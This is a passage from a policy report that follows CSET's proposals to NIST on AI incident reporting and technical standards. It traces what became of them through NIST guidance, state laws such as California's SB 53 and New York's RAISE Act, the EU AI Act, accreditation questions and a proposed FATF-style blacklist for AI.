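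It is hard to say how much of the overlap came from CSET. NIST's question already used some of the same terms, and near-miss reporting is long established in aviation. Hoffmann and Frase had also discussed AI harm with NIST and the OECD while developing their framework, and matched their terms to those organisations' where they could. CSET and NIST could therefore have taken terms from each other well before the consultation.

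### Incidents in the misuse-risk guidelines

The second draft of the misuse-risk guidelines gives more detail on where reports should go. In Practice 7.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to define which misuse events they will report, collect verified reports in a standard format, and share them with incident databases and other developers. In Practice 6.3, it recommended channels for reporting misuse, with protection and rewards for people who use them. The institute also said members of the public could report misuse to the police, databases and companies, much like CSET's citizen reporting.

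The main difference is that NIST's draft lets each developer decide what to report, while CSET wanted regulators to decide. The draft also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would exclude both the emergency calls and the overcharges in the example above. For its advice on reporting, the institute cited the OECD's incident monitor, a paper on the AI Incident Database and a study of how organisations document incidents.

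### Mandatory reporting since 2024

Dixon and Frase found voluntary guidance inadequate and objected that the American approach sent incident reports back to the companies involved, which did little for accountability. They proposed common federal rules for all three kinds of reporting, with reports going to an independent body. They also wanted an agency to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Their follow-up, *AI Incidents* (2025), set out standard content for mandatory reports, which they thought should also guide voluntary and citizen reporting. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* later used incident data to study how AI leads to harm in practice.

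*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a lighter system. It asked Congress to set up a national reporting hub that companies could use voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries. It considers mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels, near-misses, and how it matters whether the agency receiving reports is also a regulator.

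Legislators have since made some reporting compulsory, mostly for the largest developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also gives the public a way to report incidents, so it combines two of CSET's three types of reporting. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

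The California law targets catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also targets a few specific dangers, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it. Three brain injuries and $24 million in overcharges would almost certainly not qualify.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to what CSET had in mind. As in the OECD's definition, a "serious incident" under the Act can lead to harm directly or indirectly. The harms include death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for a death. AI that ranks emergency calls is on the Act's high-risk list, so the three brain injuries would count, but the overcharges probably would not. However, a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk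 systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

Most AI incidents therefore still become public only if a journalist, researcher or volunteer notices them. The founder of the AI Incident Database wrote on its website that this work is probably at an impasse unless companies bring their lawyers and engineers closer together.

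## What did CSET propose for AI standards, and what became of it?

A technical standard is a written, agreed way of doing something, such as testing a smoke alarm or managing the risks of software. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". In the United States, private organisations write most standards, with the federal government as one member among many, and companies usually follow them by choice. Voluntary standards can still have legal effects. As NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) explains, a company that follows the European standards supporting the EU's AI Act will be presumed to comply with the Act. Part 3 of the request for information had promised this plan, NIST AI 100-5.

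CSET's advice on standards came from a workshop it held with another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, in five sessions between July and October 2022. Speakers explained how standards work in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) presents eleven recommendations for AI drawn from those sessions, and CSET sent six of them to NIST in nearly the same words. The workshop took place a year before the executive order, so it was not designed around NIST's tasks, and most of the six recommendations need someone other than NIST to act.

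| Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Research on how to use accreditation bodies | An independent research organisation |
| Funds for buying standards, whistleblower protection, anonymous risk reports | Professional associations |
| An online portal for technical developments | NIST |
| Testbeds for voluntary standards | NIST |
| Twice-yearly summits | Standards bodies |
| An AI counterpart of the Financial Action Task Force | The US government and other countries |

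NIST could have built the portal and the testbeds itself. It could have encouraged the rest, but it had no power to make a professional association set up a fund or to create an international body.

### Who checks the certifiers?

Suppose a ten-person company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a large customer wants proof that the company follows a standard for managing AI. The company hires a certifier to inspect its work and issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and applies the standard consistently.

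This matters because the company chooses its own certifier. Narayanan and colleagues warned that without accreditation, companies may go to the most lenient one, making the certificate worth very little. They thought existing accreditors, such as the UK Accreditation Service, should take on AI by default. But people were still working out what the risks of AI were, and an accreditor might lack the skills or incentives to judge whether a certifier had looked for the right ones. CSET therefore wanted an organisation outside the certification business to study the question. In its report, it had asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget to order the study, but it left this out of its response to NIST, so nobody was responsible for starting the work.

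In its plan, NIST sorted topics for AI standards into three tiers by urgency and readiness. It put conformity assessment, or checking that someone meets a standard, in the middle tier, for topics that are needed but not ready. NIST reasoned that nobody can check whether a company follows a practice until a standard defines it. The main international committee on AI had published 28 documents by June 2024, and only three focused on measurement.

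The one exception was the committee's work on AI management systems. It had published a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and was drafting requirements for the organisations that certify companies against it. This addresses part of CSET's concern, but the work was international and NIST was not leading it. NIST's plan does not include a study of accreditors. CSET could reply that such a study is most useful early, before certifiers have built businesses on easy checks. Narayanan and colleagues had noticed that AI certification services were already appearing.

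### Help for small firms and for people who report problems

A single private standard can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may need several. CSET suggested that professional organisations such as the Association for Computing Machinery set up funds to buy access for small and medium-sized businesses. In workplace safety, a $180 annual membership of the American Society of Safety Professionals similarly includes access to industry standards.

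For the ten-person company, though, the document is probably the smallest expense. Narayanan and colleagues cited an EU estimate that a small business without a quality management system would spend a couple of hundred thousand euros on compliance for one high-risk AI product. To address this, they separately recommended an office in the Commerce Department to help companies comply. They modelled it on the federal workplace safety programme, in which advisers help small businesses fix hazards without reporting them to inspectors. CSET left this recommendation out of its response, perhaps because Congress would have had to create the office.

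NIST recommended exploring ways to widen access to standards that are not free, mainly for users in developing countries. It also suggested training and handbooks for small companies, but it did not propose a fund. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), which NIST reissued in April 2025 after the executive order was revoked, made only minor editorial updates and kept this advice.

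CSET also wanted professional organisations to protect employees who report that their company is violating an AI standard, though it didn't say how. Such an organisation could pay for an employee's lawyer or keep their name secret, but it could not stop the company from firing them.

In action GV-2.1-005 of the Generative AI Profile, NIST suggested that organisations create mechanisms to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law, has caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. The employer would run this scheme, whereas CSET wanted an outside association to do it. The action also covers fewer complaints than CSET's proposal. An engineer who finds that the company skipped a step in a voluntary standard might not qualify for protection, because skipping it may be neither illegal nor provably dangerous.

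The associations would also collect reports of AI risks from people in industry, remove anything that could identify a company, and share at least a summary with government and industry. CSET thought companies would let their staff take part if it could not damage their reputations. But this anonymity would also prevent outsiders from checking a report or pressing the company to fix the fault.

NIST's plan includes no such scheme. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants, and in late 2026 it was still considering how to share incident information. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing as an area for future work.

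### Recording who decides what

NIST could act directly on CSET's advice about documentation. CSET wanted organisations to divide an AI system's life into stages and record how they make the decisions at each one. For the company with the ranking software, the record for the decision to release it might look like this:

| What CSET wanted in the record | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Who signs off on tasks | The head of engineering |
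| Who may accept risk | Only the chief executive |
| Entry criteria | Testers have run the software on 5,000 past applications |
| Exit criteria | Equally qualified men and women get similar rankings |
| Resources | A statistician for three weeks, test data, computing time |
| People affected who have no say in the decision | Recruiters and job applicants |

Separating the first two rows is probably the most useful part. An engineer can confirm that the tests ran properly, but someone more senior should decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable, particularly when a customer is waiting. CSET thought such records would also help organisations prioritise the actions in the AI RMF by attaching a person and a date to each.

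The Generative AI Profile has two similar actions. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggested minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, which are much like CSET's exit criteria. In GV-4.1-003, it suggested oversight by senior leaders, lawyers and others from problem formulation until the system is shut down. Neither action specifies who may accept risk or what resources each stage needs. The overlap could also easily have arisen without CSET, since the AI RMF had called for documented roles and responsibilities in 2023, and the international committee published a standard on AI life cycle processes the same year.

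NIST returned to documentation in July 2026 with a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The draft is meant to help developers describe their models and datasets to the public, and it lists fields that they should or could fill in. CSET's record is mainly for the organisation's own use, so it has little in common with NIST's templates.

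### Keeping up with the technology

Standards are slow to write. Narayanan and colleagues reported that between 1981 and 2010 the federal workplace safety agency took over seven years on average to issue a standard. They admired NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but its first update took four years, which they considered too slow for AI.

CSET proposed an online portal, attached to the AI RMF as an unofficial addendum. Companies would post technical developments as they happened, for example that a task that once needed a data centre can now run on a laptop. They could also try out wording for future guidance, so that NIST would have material ready when it revised the framework. NIST would check the quality of submissions. CSET did not discuss why companies would be candid. They would presumably be glad to announce impressive results, but much less willing to reveal trade secrets or dangerous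 capabilities.

NIST does not seem to have built the portal, and it has not quickly revised the AI RMF, which dates from January 2023. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page stated only that version 1.0 "is being revised", and no finished revision seems to have appeared by early December. The wait is now almost as long as the one CSET complained about. The revision also has a political purpose. According to NIST (2026), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Meanwhile, NIST has kept the framework current with supplements, including the Generative AI Profile and a planned profile for critical infrastructure.

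NIST's "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, comes closer to what CSET wanted from the portal. NIST asks the public which standards are most urgent, publishes an outline, turns it into a full draft, revises the draft after more comments, and submits it to a standards body. People can therefore argue over the wording before the formal process starts, as they could have on CSET's portal. But NIST picks the topics and writes the text, which goes to a standards body instead of into the AI RMF.

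The project has not been especially fast. NIST offered four topics and took up two, documentation and the testing of AI systems. The first full draft, on documentation, took sixteen months. Comments on it were due by 16 September, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the US. NIST's page for the project, last updated in July 2026, still had only an outline on testing. A standards body may rewrite any draft it receives. NIST described the project as a response to stakeholders who had "repeatedly emphasized" the need for speed and for wider expertise. CSET was one of many groups asking for speed.

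### Trying out the standards themselves

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already authorised NIST to create testbeds for safe and trustworthy AI. CSET wanted cyber ranges for red-teaming, as well as testbeds that worked like regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, but with voluntary standards instead of regulations.

The ten-person company could bring its software to a testbed, where experts would help it find out whether the software met a standard on bias. NIST would also learn when a standard was out of date, for example if it assumed that the software gave each applicant a score, but newer products wrote a paragraph about each applicant.

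In its plan, NIST agreed that people know too little about whether standards work. It said that most standards organisations do not track the impact of their standards, and that downloads and sales are "at best loose proxies" for use. It called for research on effectiveness and suggested that potential users help determine whether a standard achieves its goals, but it did not commit to a testbed.

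By March 2026, NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity to help companies adopt AI and "inform standards". The pilots try out uses of AI, and the AI Technology Evaluation programme that NIST began in July tests models, so both could give standards writers useful evidence. Neither gives companies a place to check whether they meet a standard, and NIST does not appear to have announced such a place.

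### Summits of standards bodies

CSET proposed that standards bodies hold summits twice a year to check that their standards are effective and compatible. The case for this is strongest for general-purpose AI, because financial and medical regulators could impose conflicting requirements on a model that both a bank and a hospital use. CSET hoped that regulators could use the summits to harmonise their reviews, although it had named standards bodies, not regulators, as the hosts.

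NIST's plan recommends regularly convening people who work on AI standards and holding periodic meetings of government experts, some of them open to outsiders, but it sets no timetable. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for meetings at least twice a year to share lessons on evaluating AI. CSET had proposed the same frequency for its summits, which it hoped would also advance evaluation metrics. But NIST listed a series of public webinars under this action, including one in March 2026 on the international standards landscape that drew more than 1,700 registrations. Webinars can inform people about conflicting standards, but the bodies that wrote those standards still have to meet to resolve the conflicts.

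### A blacklist for AI?

CSET's most ambitious proposal was that the United States start discussions on an AI counterpart of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). This would build on the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 had been negotiating shared principles for advanced AI.

The FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year it publishes two lists of countries that enforce those standards weakly. Countries on the grey list are fixing their deficiencies under increased monitoring. The FATF calls on its members to apply extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on the black list.

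The lists hurt countries by changing how banks behave. If a bank in Paris receives a payment from a company in a blacklisted country, it has to find out who owns the company, where the money came from and what it is for. These checks cost money, and a mistake could bring a fine, so the bank may drop the customer. If enough banks do the same, honest businesses in the listed country struggle to trade and borrow, and they press their government to reform, which can work even if the government does not care about its reputation.

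Narayanan and colleagues reported that 72 of 98 listed countries (73%) had improved their systems and come off the lists, and concluded that the lists were effective. That rate is impressive, but it is limited as evidence because the FATF itself decides when a country has improved enough, some countries might have reformed anyway, and better rules do not always reduce money laundering.

In CSET's version, the grey list would name companies and countries that had engaged in "questionable conduct around AI", and the black list those with a documented history of unsafe behaviour that resisted change. CSET argued that the threat of public censure would encourage companies to invest in safety early, and that the lists would help buyers and users of AI see who was ignoring good practice. The lists would also not have to wait for new regulation, an advantage when Congress had passed no comprehensive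 AI law.

The proposal's weak point is that CSET did not say who would take the banks' role of putting pressure on those listed. Governments could refuse to buy from a listed company, or chip makers and cloud providers could refuse to supply it, but somebody would have to require them to. Without that requirement, the lists would rely on embarrassment. A company that sells to hospitals might fear being listed, but one that gives its model away, or whose customers don't care, could ignore it.

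An AI body would also need agreed standards to judge companies against, as the FATF has, and "questionable conduct" is not a standard. NIST's argument that conformity assessment must wait for defined practices applies even more strongly here, because wrongly listing a company could ruin it. Narayanan and colleagues suggested blacklisting anyone who routinely deploys harmful AI products, but the body would then have to decide how much harm is too much, and CSET itself had told NIST that the severity of different types of harm is hard to compare.

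Including companies in the lists would also require G7 governments to be willing to list their own leading AI companies. If they listed only foreign ones, the lists would look like trade policy. The lists would be hard to reconcile with CSET's plan for anonymous reporting, because companies would share information on the promise that it could not harm their reputations, and the body deciding whom to blacklist could not use it against them.

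NIST could not have created such a body, and its plan includes nothing like one. For diplomacy, NIST suggested exchanges between experts and shared principles in joint statements. It wanted countries to adopt AI standards voluntarily and to see them as neutral, which would be harder if a group of governments used them to blacklist others. American policy has since moved further from the idea. By March 2026, one of CAISI's stated aims was to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". CAISI does publish critical evaluations of Chinese models, but these are one government's findings about particular products and do not oblige anyone to stop using them.
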